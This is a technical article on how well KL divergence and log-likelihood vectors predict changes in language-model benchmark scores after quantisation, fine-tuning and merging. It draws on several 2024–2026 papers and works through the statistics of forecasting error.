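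Suppose a starting model scores 70.0% on GSM8K, and a 4-bit copy with an average KL of 0.10 scores 67.0%, a loss of 3 points. If the loss is proportional to KL, a second copy with a KL of 0.03 should lose 0.9 points and score 69.1%.

The standard error of one GSM8K score at this level is 1.3 points, which is more than the predicted loss of 0.9 points. The paired comparison is more precise. If 3% of the second copy's answers flip, the standard error of the change is about 0.5 points. The calibration adds its own error. With flips on 10% of the questions, the first copy's 3-point loss has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the predicted loss for the second copy could easily have been 0.6 or 1.2 points. Even if the straight line were exactly right, the forecast would miss the measured change by about 0.4 points on average, compared with about 0.9 points for a forecast of no change. For a copy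 with a KL of 0.005, the predicted loss is 0.15 points, which is too small to detect with a benchmark of this size, and the two forecasts are practically equivalent.

### The 0.01 threshold

To find out how accuracy depends on KL, Helcig and colleagues damaged six models in a controlled way. They added uniform random noise to the weights, scaled to the spread of values in each weight matrix so that it resembled rounding error, and then raised the noise in steps. At each level they measured the KL divergence from the undamaged model and tested the damaged one on five groups of tasks:

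- reasoning (ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA)
- knowledge (MMLU and TriviaQA)
- mathematics (GSM8K and MATH)
- code (HumanEval and MBPP)
- retrieval (NeedleBench, which hides facts in a long text for the model to find)

All six models kept their original accuracy while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. As it rose further, accuracy fell, roughly in proportion to the divergence for slightly damaged models and by an amount that depended on the task for badly damaged ones. Retrieval tasks were the most robust. Mathematics and code were more sensitive, probably because one wrong token in a long solution can spoil the answer. Larger models tolerated a larger divergence before their scores dropped.

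Scores can fall in a straight line from a KL of zero and still look flat up to 0.01 if the loss in that range is too small to see. On one 8-billion-parameter model discussed below, the line implies a loss of 1.2% of the score at a KL of 0.01, and Helcig and colleagues put the ordinary run-to-run variation of unmodified models at about 1%. The threshold marks the point where damage becomes visible on these benchmarks, and a more precise benchmark would probably show it at a lower KL.

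The 0.01 figure also depends on how KL is measured. Helcig and colleagues add up the KL terms only for the ten tokens to which the starting model gives the highest probability. These usually hold nearly all the probability, but the result is not identical to a KL over the whole vocabulary. The measured KL can also vary with the set-up. For plain 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B, they report a KL of 0.028 in one comparison and 0.037 in another. A forecaster who borrows someone else's threshold or slope should therefore use the same text and settings.

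Their measurements of published quantised models provide a small test of the straight line. QTIP and YAQA are quantisation methods, and recovery is averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Method | KL | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | QTIP, 4-bit | 0.0172 | 97.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QTIP, 3-bit | 0.0510 | 96.00% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | QTIP, 4-bit | 0.0244 | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | YAQA, 4-bit | 0.0150 | 99.5% |

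Calibrated on the 4-bit copy of the 8B model, the line predicts that the 3-bit copy will lose 6.1% of its score, but it lost 4.0%. The line was therefore off by 2.1 points, while the no-change forecast would have been off by 4.0, which gives the line a skill of about 0.47 on this single case. On the 70B model, the QTIP copy had a higher KL than the YAQA copy but kept more of its score. A line calibrated on the YAQA copy predicts a loss of 0.8% for the QTIP copy, which lost 0.1%, so the no-change forecast was closer. The 8B model's slope predicts a loss of 2.9% for the same copy, a much larger error.

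Helcig and colleagues built the calibration to choose bit widths. Their program assigns each layer between 2 and 8 bits and looks for the smallest model whose predicted KL stays under the threshold for 99% recovery. It produced copies of four models with 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight on average, and their recoveries ranged from 99.1% to 100.3%. All the copies met the 99% target, and for three of the four models the copy was smaller than a plain 4-bit one. These results are a weak test of forecasting, because a prediction of no change would have been wrong by at most 0.9 percentage points.

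They recommend calibrating on a copy with a clear loss, such as a plain 4-bit one, and advise against 3-bit copies, which may lie beyond the straight part of the curve. They also measure the chosen copy's actual KL and reject the result if the ratio of actual to predicted KL differs more than twofold from its value at calibration. However, a plain 4-bit copy does not always show a clear loss. The one of Llama-3.3-70B lost only 0.2% on average, while run-to-run variation was about 1%, so a slope based on that loss would mostly reflect chance.

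An average over benchmarks can also hide which benchmarks lose accuracy. The plain 4-bit copy of Qwen3-8B dropped from 71.2% to 60.0% on MMLU with written-out reasoning. On GSM8K it rose from 79.2% to 80.7%, and on each of the other five tests it lost at most 1.6 points. A single average KL can't predict both the 11-point drop and the small gain, so predicting the change on a particular benchmark requires a slope for that benchmark.

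### The calibration applied to other quantisation methods

*G2PTQ* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) allows a larger test. It compares several ways of quantising the same models, and reports each quantised copy's KL and its average accuracy on seven commonsense question sets. These results show how well the straight line would have predicted accuracy, although the paper did not use KL to forecast it.

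For each of three models, the crudest 4-bit copy, made by plain rounding, can serve as the calibration point. The line through that point gives forecasts for ten other copies of the same model, five 4-bit and five 3-bit, made by more careful methods. Every copy lost accuracy, so the average loss equals the average error of the no-change forecast.

| Model | Calibration copy | 4-bit: average loss | 4-bit: error of the line | 4-bit: skill | 3-bit: average loss | 3-bit: error of the line | 3-bit: skill |
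|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | KL 0.145, lost 3.7 points | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | KL 0.192, lost 3.5 points | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.46 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | KL 0.584, lost 7.9 points | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0.61 | 12.3 | 4.2 | 0.66 |

The line beats the no-change forecast in all six groups. On Llama 3 8B, it predicts the scores of the 3-bit copies to within 0.4 points on average after calibration on a single benchmarked copy, even though that copy's KL divergence is far above the range that Helcig and colleagues recommend.

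On the two smaller models, the line predicts too small a loss for every copy but one, because copies with similar KLs can lose very different amounts. For Qwen3.5 2B, the plain rounded 4-bit copy has a KL of 0.192 and lost 3.5 points, while one of the 3-bit copies has a KL of 0.199 and lost 7.7. The rounded copy lost little for its KL, so the line through it is too shallow for the rest. A second calibration copy made with a different method would have revealed the problem, but would have required another benchmark run.

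The slope also differs greatly between models. At a KL of about 0.1, Qwen3 0.6B lost 3.5 points, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters, lost only 0.3. At 2 bits per weight, KL no longer reliably ranks even copies of the same model by accuracy. Two 2-bit copies of Llama 3 8B have KLs of 0.836 and 0.865, and the one with the larger KL is 5 points more accurate.

### Flips that cancel

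A compressed model can change many of its answers and keep its score, as Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues pointed out in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), two years before the work above. They separated capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, which score each model on its own, from distance metrics, such as KL and the percentage of flips, which compare the compressed model with its original. They found that KL, computed over the tokens of all the answer options in a multiple-choice test, correlated well with flips.

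Going from flips to a score takes one more quantity. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) writes the quantised model's score as

$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{\text{ref}} + \frac{V(2f - 1)}{N}$$

where $\text{score}_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's score, $V$ is the number of flips, $N$ is the number of questions and $f$ is the share of flips that went from wrong to right. With an $f$ of 0.5 the score doesn't change, however many answers flip. A forecast of the score needs both $V$ and $f$, and KL is mainly informative about $V$. According to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), Nikolić and colleagues found that KL tracks how much two models disagree and not which of them is right.

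*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* itself examines the step from divergence to flips across nine families of compression methods. It relates them to the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The flip rate was roughly equal to the total variation distance and followed a power law in KL divergence. If probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 change to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, for example, the total variation distance is 0.10.

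One would expect a power law because, for small changes, KL grows with the square of the differences in probability. The two QTIP copies of Llama-3.1-8B fit this pattern. KL tripled from the 4-bit to the 3-bit copy, while the total variation distance rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, a factor of 1.7, or about the square root of 3.

If flips grow only with the square root of KL, accuracy can still fall in proportion to KL, as long as a growing share of them go from right to wrong. Figures for Llama-3.1-8B on PIQA, a two-option test about everyday physical tasks, are consistent with this. In one 4-bit copy, 4.1% of the answers flipped, almost half of them from wrong to right, and accuracy fell by 0.1 points. In a 2-bit copy, 10.7% flipped, only 37% of them from wrong to right, and accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Slight damage mostly affects questions on which the model was nearly undecided, where a flip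 is about as likely to help as to hurt. Heavier damage also affects questions that the model had answered confidently, and more often correctly.

### Five models at five levels of quantisation

The PIQA figures come from *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Each model ran in its original 16-bit form and in five compressed forms, from 8 bits down to 2, for a total of 120 runs. The paper measured divergence over the whole vocabulary at one position per question, directly after the prompt. It used the total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL but compares each distribution with the average of the two. It didn't compute KL between the models, so the results don't test the 0.01 threshold, but they do show that output divergence and accuracy can be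 only loosely connected.

These are the results for the 2-bit copies on PIQA:

| Model | Total variation distance | Flips | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.055 | 6.9% | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.257 | 10.7% | −2.7 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.263 | 12.2% | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 17.0% | −7.6 |
| Teuken-7B | 0.583 | 10.8% | −2.6 |

Mistral lost more accuracy than Teuken, although its output moved only about a tenth as far. Accuracy loss is also nonlinear in distance within a single model. A 4-bit copy of Teuken had a distance of 0.560 and lost 0.2 points, while the 2-bit copy had a distance of 0.583 and lost 2.6 points. Someone who calibrated on the 4-bit copy would have forecast almost no loss at 2 bits.

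This is probably due in part to the divergence covering every token that could follow the prompt, while the benchmark score depended on the probabilities of complete answer options. If a model becomes more likely to start its answer with a line break, the divergence will be large even if the relative probabilities of the options stay the same. Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping the vocabulary into answer options can never increase the distance, so a divergence measured over the whole vocabulary may overstate the change that affects the score.

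The no-change forecast does well on these models. Across 40 PIQA and MMLU results for copies with 4 bits or more, accuracy changed by 0.4 points on average, compared with 3.1 points at 2 bits. MMLU scores are easy to forecast here because the originals scored only 29% to 34% on a test where guessing yields about 25%. On PIQA, where the originals scored between 69% and 79%, the average change at 4 bits or more was still only 0.5 points.

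On the other two benchmarks, some scores are poor measures of ability. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and always answering yes scores 62.2%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.3% before quantisation and 62.2% after quantisation to 2 bits. Quantisation flipped 72.3% of its answers, with 45.1% going from wrong to right and 27.2% from right to wrong. A forecast based on divergence would have predicted a loss, but the quantised copy gained 18 points by giving the same answer to nearly every question.

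Gemma-2B is an example of how poorly the size of a divergence predicts the number of flips. The total variation distance between the original model and a 4-bit copy was 0.164 on BoolQ and 0.166 on CausalBench, a test of causal reasoning. On BoolQ no answers flipped, because both models always answered yes. On CausalBench 98.7% flipped, because the original always answered no and the copy almost always answered yes. Accuracy on CausalBench changed by only 1.2 points, since about half of the correct answers are yes.

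### A measure of damage or a forecast of the score

Many of these papers argue that divergence measures damage better than accuracy does. The argument is convincing for a developer choosing between two copies of a model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.2% on MMLU in one 4-bit format and 32.1% in another, with nearly the same memory use, but its total variation distances were 0.055 and 0.221. The accuracies give no reason to prefer either format, but the distances favour the first because it behaves much more like the original.

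Quantisation can also have practical drawbacks that accuracy doesn't measure, such as longer reasoning. Helcig and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K three times per question and counted the tokens it used to reason before answering. A plain 4-bit copy was no less accurate than the original but used 2.9% more reasoning tokens, a small difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. A copy with about 5.7 bits per weight, chosen to keep its output probabilities close to the original's, used no more reasoning tokens than the original.

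Divergence is useful here because it is sensitive, but that also makes it less useful for forecasting, since KL can rise because of changes that don't affect the benchmark score. Liu and colleagues call KL "a reliable proxy" for overall degradation and cite its strong correlation with accuracy in earlier work. Such a correlation is easy to obtain across copies that range from nearly perfect to ruined, just as it is across a mix of large and small models. *Displacement Is Not Direction* concentrates on the harder case, in which all the quantised models perform close to the original, and on a wider range of tasks, including coding, tool use and instruction following. Qamar and colleagues are also careful, stating that their measures do not establish correctness and proposing no universal threshold for deployment.

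KL can help someone pick the most faithful of several quantised copies without running a benchmark. Predicting a copy's score from KL requires calibration on the same model, and even then KL helps mainly where the loss is large enough to matter. In the results above, that usually meant quantisation to 3 bits or fewer, or a small model.

### Rounding errors in small KL values

Software can also compute KL divergence incorrectly. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined the KL functions of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*. A true KL divergence can't be negative, but users have reported negative results since 2019. The usual advice has been to replace negative values with zero, which hides the error without correcting it.

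The errors arise when two distributions are very close. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and its quantised copy gives them 0.501 and 0.499. The KL is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.501} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.499} \approx -0.000999 + 0.001001 = 0.000002$$

The KL is about 500 times smaller than either term. A 16-bit number holds only three or four significant digits, so storing the logarithm of 0.501 in 16 bits can shift its term by up to 0.0001, about 60 times the correct KL. The computed KL may then be far too large, zero or negative.

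Yang and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 16,384 tokens of encyclopaedia text. They made two 8-bit copies with different methods and computed the KL in 16-bit precision. PyTorch's standard function understated the average by 19.0% for one copy and 4.4% for the other, and it returned negative values at 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens. With the function's default averaging, the result was exactly zero for both copies. A second PyTorch function returned infinity at almost every token, because about 38% of the probabilities were too small for the 16-bit format and became zero.

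They also used KL to rank the model's 28 layers by sensitivity, which helps a developer decide which layers to leave at full precision. Quantising one layer at a time to 8 bits produced divergences of only 0.00004 to 0.00026. The standard function gave a negative average KL for 24 of the 28 layers and put 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order. In another 16-bit format, up to 158 pairs were in the wrong order. In the worst case, the developer would have kept four wrong layers out of eight at full precision, which raised the true KL of the resulting model by 9.8%. The most common configuration still selected the right layers.

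Even with a corrected function, rounding the input probabilities to 16 bits caused errors of at least 1% on more than 96% of the tokens. Yang and colleagues instead subtract one model's logits from the other's before converting anything to probabilities, and rewrite the KL divergence as a sum of terms that can't be negative. Their version matched a high-precision reference at every token.

These errors usually have little effect on a forecast of accuracy, because they are largest for the copies closest to the original, where the predicted loss is negligible anyway. If a KL of 0.001 comes out 19% too low and the slope is 30 points per unit, the forecast changes by less than 0.01 points. The errors can mislead someone who compares two nearly perfect copies or trusts a reported zero or infinity. The reversed rankings concern layers within one model, so they don't show that published rankings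 of whole models are wrong.

### From quantised models to fine-tuned ones

Helcig and colleagues established their threshold using random noise and quantisation. Fine-tuning is different because the developer wants the model's output to change. A large KL after fine-tuning may mean that the model has forgotten something, learned what it was supposed to learn, or started answering in a different style.

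With a positive slope, the straight-line formula can't predict a score above the starting one. Suppose a model scores 40% on a mathematics test, and fine-tuning on worked solutions raises this to 55% with a KL of 0.30. With a slope of 30 points per unit, learned on quantised copies, the formula predicts a loss of 9 points, to 31%. This is wrong by 24 points, while a forecast of no change is wrong by 15, so the formula's skill is −0.6.

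Even quantised copies sometimes predict text better than the original model. Liu and colleagues report a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a KL divergence of 0.096 and a perplexity of 4.55 on the test text, compared with 4.70 for the original. The copy's accuracy on questions was nevertheless slightly lower.

A low KL does carry over, with conditions. Suppose a model picks the most probable answer option, and its favourite leads the next by a margin $m$. For the answer to change, at least $m/2$ of the probability has to move, so the total variation distance must be at least $m/2$. Pinsker's inequality states that this distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. The answer therefore can't change while

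$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} < \frac{m^2}{2}$$

If the most likely answer leads the next by 20 percentage points, the KL divergence at that position has to reach 0.02 before the answer can change. This also holds for fine-tuned and merged models, because the bound doesn't depend on how the weights changed.

A low KL guarantees little change in the benchmark score only if it is measured at the position where the model answers the question. An average over encyclopaedia articles gives no such guarantee. Rounding disturbs weights throughout the model, so its effects are likely to appear in almost any text, but fine-tuning can barely change the model's predictions on encyclopaedia text while completely changing how it responds to a mathematics problem. A forecaster would therefore have to measure the KL on prompts that resemble the benchmark, which doesn't require an answer key. If the KL is very low on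 those prompts, the no-change forecast is probably safe. If it is high, the score could rise or fall, and predicting which requires a measurement that distinguishes better predictions from worse ones.

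## Benchmark scores of a thousand public models, predicted from their text likelihoods

The log-likelihood of a text shows whether a model's predictions have improved, which a KL divergence does not. It is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole text, so it is higher when the model predicts the text better. In *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025) measured it for 1,018 public models on the same 10,000 texts and used each model's 10,000 values to predict its benchmark scores. The predictions correlate strongly with the actual scores, even for types of model absent from the predictor's training data. It is much less clear that the method can distinguish two fine-tunes of the same model.

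### The log-likelihood vector

The log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to a text's actual tokens:

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A text of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a log-likelihood of $\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.2 + \ln 0.1 = \ln 0.01$, or about −4.6. Because this sum covers the whole text, it is comparable across models that split text into tokens differently.

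Oyama and colleagues took their texts from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, biomedical papers, program code, court opinions and other text that many developers have used as training data. Each text is at most 1,024 bytes long, and the average is 972. A thousand of the models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, came from a public leaderboard, and the other 18 came from DeepSeek. One graphics card takes about ten minutes to process a model with 7 billion parameters. Each model then has a list of 10,000 log-likelihoods, called its log-likelihood vector, which anyone can compare with those of the other models without running any of them again.

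Two subtractions turn these vectors into coordinates:

1. From each model's values, subtract the model's own average over all texts. This removes how well it predicts text in general and leaves a profile of the texts it predicts relatively well.
2. From each text's values, subtract the average over all models. This removes the pattern that all models share, such as finding one text harder than another.

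Suppose A is a starting model, B is A fine-tuned on mathematics, and C is an unrelated model. The three texts are an encyclopaedia article, a computer program and a mathematics problem.

| Model | Article | Program | Mathematics | Average | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −90 | −100 | −110 | −100 | 10, 0, −10 | 4, −1, −3 |
| B | −96 | −106 | −110 | −104 | 8, −2, −6 | 2, −3, 1 |
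| C | −120 | −115 | −125 | −120 | 0, 5, −5 | −6, 4, 2 |

Fine-tuning made B worse at predicting the article and the program. This raises its mathematics coordinate from −3 to 1, even though its log-likelihood on the mathematics problem is the same as A's.

### Why squared distance approximates KL divergence

If $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the coordinates of two models and $N$ is the number of texts,

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i, p_j) \approx \mathrm{Var}(\ell_i - \ell_j) \approx \frac{\lVert q_i - q_j \rVert^2}{N}$$

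In the example, the coordinates of A and B differ by 2, 2 and −4. The squares of these differences add up to 24, and their average over the three texts is 8. The estimated KL divergence is half that average, which is 4. The same calculation gives 25 for A and C, and 19 for B and C. The fine-tune is therefore much closer to its starting model than either is to C, the unrelated model.

When models $i$ and $j$ assign similar probabilities to texts, the KL divergence between them is about half the variance of their log-likelihood difference, $d(x) = \log p_i(x) - \log p_j(x)$. The KL divergence is the average of $d$ over texts drawn from model $i$. Because model $j$'s probabilities add up to 1, the average of $e^{-d}$ over those texts is also 1. For small $d$, $e^{-d} \approx 1 - d + d^2/2$, so the average of $d$ is about half the average of $d^2$. The average of $d^2$ is close to the variance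 of $d$, because the two differ only by the square of the average of $d$, which is much smaller.

The calculation assumes that the two models give each text similar probabilities and that the texts resemble what the models would write. Oyama and colleagues tested the approximation on 287 models with the same vocabulary. The exact KL divergence over whole texts is impractical to compute, so they compared the squared distances with a KL estimate computed from individual tokens. The correlation was 0.904, but the squared distances ran up to around 50,000 and the token-based estimates only to around 8,000. The distances are therefore better for identifying which models are close together than for measuring the exact KL divergence.

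### Predicting six benchmark scores

Between April 2023 and June 2024, the leaderboard published scores on six benchmarks: ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, GSM8K, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. Oyama and colleagues removed models with missing scores, which left 996.

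They predicted each score as a weighted sum of a model's 10,000 coordinates, with a separate set of weights for each benchmark. With ten times as many weights as models, ordinary regression could match the training scores perfectly and still be useless on new models. They therefore used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. If $v$ is the list of scores, $Q$ is the table of coordinates and $w$ is the list of weights, it minimises

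$$\lVert v - Qw \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

A larger $\alpha$ keeps the weights smaller. They chose it by testing different values within the training models.

To separate training from test models, they sorted the models into 29 types, such as Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon, and divided the types into five groups. They tested the regression on each group in turn after training it on the other four. They repeated this with five different divisions, and also ran a version that assigned models to the groups at random. The table gives the average correlation over the five divisions, and the result of using only a model's average log-likelihood, which amounts to ranking models by perplexity.

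| Benchmark | Coordinates, split by type | Coordinates, random split | Average log-likelihood only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.941 | 0.968 | 0.453 |
| HellaSwag | 0.904 | 0.939 | 0.598 |
| MMLU | 0.924 | 0.960 | 0.346 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.889 | 0.952 | 0.072 |
| WinoGrande | 0.934 | 0.960 | 0.508 |
| GSM8K | 0.864 | 0.931 | 0.239 |
| Average of the six | 0.947 | 0.973 | 0.395 |

Averaging each model's predictions over the five divisions by type raises the correlation for the six-benchmark average slightly, to 0.953.

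The coordinates predict benchmark scores far better than average log-likelihood does because the regression can weight texts differently for each benchmark. Passages from scientific papers, for example, may be more useful than old novels for predicting a model's GSM8K score. Adding the average log-likelihood to the coordinates made almost no difference. The coordinates already predicted it with a correlation of 0.989, although the first subtraction had removed it. One can apparently infer a great deal about a model's overall quality from its relative strengths.

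Oyama and colleagues evaluated the predictions by correlation, not by their error in points. But a correlation $r$ sets a lower limit on the typical (root-mean-square) error, equal to the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$. For GSM8K, the limit is half the standard deviation. For the six-benchmark average, the standard deviation is about 13 points among the first 93 models with an average score in the paper's alphabetical list. The correlation for this average is 0.947, so the typical error is at least about 4 points, which is several times larger than the effect of most 4-bit quantisation.

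### Near-copies in the training data

An earlier version of *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) used only random splits and reported a correlation of 0.976 for the six-benchmark average. It cautioned that prediction might become easier when fine-tunes of the same model fall on both sides of the split, and the later comparison confirmed this. The predictions leave about 5% of the variance in the six-benchmark average unexplained with random splits and 10% with splits by type. For TruthfulQA, the unexplained share rises from 9% to 21%.

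The collection contains many near-copies. Five uploads under other names have an estimated KL divergence of exactly zero from Meta's Llama-2-7b, and a re-upload of Llama-3-8B is almost as close to the original. A random train-test split can easily separate an original from its copy.

Splitting by type reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because models with a common ancestor can be assigned different types. The labels come mainly from the architecture named in each model's settings. That left 587 models labelled simply "llama", which Oyama and colleagues divided into three generations using tags, names and creation dates. They couldn't place 217 of them, which became a separate type. A Llama-2 fine-tune with an uninformative name could therefore be in the training data while Llama-2 itself was in the test data. Another model, judging by its name, is built from TinyLlama but is labelled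 as a different architecture, Mixtral. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and advise interpreting the results conservatively. The split is still a serious test for most models, since the regression had to predict scores for nearly all the Mistral fine-tunes without learning from any of the others.

An earlier method, by Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, also held out one family at a time, and it works without access to a model's probabilities. It gives each model 128 unfinished lines of text, samples 32 continuations of each and compares only their first four characters, so that different vocabularies don't matter. If $P_1(a \mid g)$ is the share of the first model's continuations of line $g$ that begin with the characters $a$, the similarity of two models is

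$$S = \frac{\sum_{g,a} P_1(a \mid g)\, P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g,a} P_1(a \mid g)^2 \, \sum_{g,a} P_2(a \mid g)^2}}$$

which is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the models never give the same continuation. The method condenses each model's similarities to all the others into 15 numbers and fits a formula that turns them into a score between 0 and 100%. Yax and colleagues report that it can predict scores on the same six benchmarks, using about a tenth of the tokens needed to run MMLU. Sampling adds noise that log-likelihoods don't have. Two identical models would usually produce slightly different sets of 32 continuations, so the method is poorly suited to detecting the effect of a light fine-tune or a careful quantisation.

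### Differences between families and differences between variants

Much of the variation in this collection comes from size and family. Of the first 93 models in alphabetical order, 20 have 3 billion parameters or fewer, and 19 of those average less than 43 points. The other 73 have at least 6 billion parameters, and 68 of them average more than 43. A model's size group alone has a correlation of about 0.63 with its score, and adding whether it carries the Mistral label raises this to about 0.78. A model's download page normally shows both its size and this label.

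The coordinates clearly contain more information than that. But all the published correlations pool different types, so they can't show how much of the extra accuracy concerns variants of one starting model. Two groups from the same list illustrate why this matters:

- The five scored models with 13 billion parameters and the Llama-2 label average between 55.2 and 57.2 points. Guessing the group's average for each would miss by only 0.6 points on average, so a method with a typical error of 4 points would be useless here.
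- The 37 models with the Mistral label range from 51.6 to 76.9 points, with a standard deviation of 6.6. A method with a typical error of 4 points would explain about 60% of the variance among them, which would help someone choose a model to download.

Whether the method beats the no-change forecast may therefore depend on how much the variants differ. A direct test would predict the scores of fine-tunes of one starting model, leave all its other descendants out of the training data, and compare the errors with those of the no-change forecast. Oyama and colleagues instead compared their method with average log-likelihood, a much weaker baseline for this purpose.

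The regression could also start from the known score and predict only the change. If $s_0$ and $q_0$ are the starting model's score and coordinates, and $q'$ are the modified model's coordinates, the forecast is

$$s_0 + w \cdot (q' - q_0)$$

In the toy example, suppose the mathematics text has a weight of 0.5 and the other two texts have a weight of zero. B's mathematics coordinate is 4 higher than A's, so the formula predicts that B will score 2 points more than A. If the coordinates don't change, the formula gives the no-change forecast. Unlike the KL line for quantised models, it can predict gains as well as losses. But weights learned from differences between families may not describe the effect of fine-tuning a single model. Models that are good at predicting scientific papers may also be good at mathematics because they are large and well trained, so further training on scientific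 papers need not improve a model's mathematics.

Oyama and colleagues also tested closely related models by merging Llama-2-7b with two of its fine-tunes in 36 proportions. Interpolating between the log-likelihoods of the three original models predicted the merged models' average log-likelihoods with a correlation of 0.969. The same experiment with Mistral-7B gave 0.973. Someone could therefore estimate how well such a merged model predicts text before making it. The experiment did not include benchmark scores, and average log-likelihood alone predicts them poorly.

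### Models that have already seen the texts

Average log-likelihood predicts benchmark scores so badly partly because the texts come from the Pile, and some developers trained their models on it. These models give the texts a high probability because their training data included the same passages or very similar ones. A fine-tune of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, which was pre-trained on the Pile, has an average log-likelihood of −557.9 and averages 35.1 points on the benchmarks. YamshadowExperiment28-7B, a much larger Mistral-type model, has a lower log-likelihood, −595.7, but averages 76.9 points.

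Oyama and colleagues use this mismatch to detect the leak. They express each model's average log-likelihood and average benchmark score as standard deviations above or below the mean of all models, then subtract the benchmark figure from the likelihood figure. A model 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on likelihood and 1.3 below it on the benchmarks has a gap of 2.1, which suggests that it predicts these texts better than its general ability would explain. On their map of all 1,018 models, the models with large gaps lie in much the same places as those whose uploaders tagged them as trained on the Pile.

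The method detects leaked measurement texts, not leaked benchmark questions. If a model has memorised the measurement texts, a formula based on average log-likelihood will predict too high a score. Training on the benchmark's own questions raises the score but barely changes how the model predicts ordinary text, so the forecast will be too low. A high score with a low likelihood doesn't prove that questions leaked, because training a model to hold conversations can also make it worse at predicting web pages.

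The two subtractions partly protect the coordinates from distortion when a model has trained on the texts. If it trained on all of them and each log-likelihood rises by 30, the first subtraction removes the whole increase. If it trained only on the program code, the code coordinates will rise and the others will fall, and the regression may overestimate the model's programming ability. The predictions remained accurate for most of the models that had trained on the Pile. A forecaster can reduce the risk further by using texts written after the models' release.

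### KL divergence after quantisation and fine-tuning

The same coordinates can show how far each kind of modification typically moves a model. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, quantised 50 of the most downloaded models to 8 and 4 bits. They also compared 66 fine-tunes with their starting models. To allow for the length of the texts, they gave all the distances in bits per byte:

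| Models compared | Median KL | Mean KL |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, trained with different random seeds | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantisation | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Random pairs of the same type | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Random pairs from the whole collection | 2.2 | 5.3 |

The means are well above the medians in every row but the first, because a few pairs are extremely far apart. Distances vary more for fine-tuning than for the other two modifications, with a standard deviation of 3.6 compared with about 2 for quantisation. At the low end of the range, Oyama and colleagues found one fine-tune of Llama-3-8B only 0.01 bits per byte from its starting model and a medical one 0.21 away.

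Kishino and colleagues also found that quantisation moves related models in almost the same direction. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two shifts in the same direction and 0 for two unrelated ones. For 8-bit quantisation, the average similarity between shifts was 0.98 among eight Llama-2 models, 0.91 among seven Llama-3 models and 0.96 among nine Mistral models. Among randomly picked models of any type, it was still 0.67. They conclude that quantisation acts as a structured change, not random noise. But the median shifts at 8 bits and 4 bits differ in size by only about 10%, and the 8-bit shift should be much smaller if rounding the weights were the main cause. Part of the shift could instead come from something both quantised versions share, such as how the software runs them.

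These values are in bits per byte, so they can't be compared directly with the KL thresholds for quantised models, such as 0.01, which are in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If a token averages four bytes, 0.44 bits per byte is about 1.2 nats per token, more than 40 times the KL divergence of 0.028 that Helcig and colleagues measured for a plain 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B.

The main reason is probably the method of estimation. Kishino and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of the tokens that occur in a text, then square the difference between two models' totals, whereas a per-token KL compares the full sets of probabilities at each position. Suppose a quantised model's log-probabilities differ from the original's by 0.05 on each of a text's 240 tokens. If the differences are randomly positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.8. If they are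 all negative, the total is −12, and its square is more than 200 times larger. Such consistent shifts can greatly increase the estimate, unless every text shifts by the same amount, in which case the first subtraction removes the shift.

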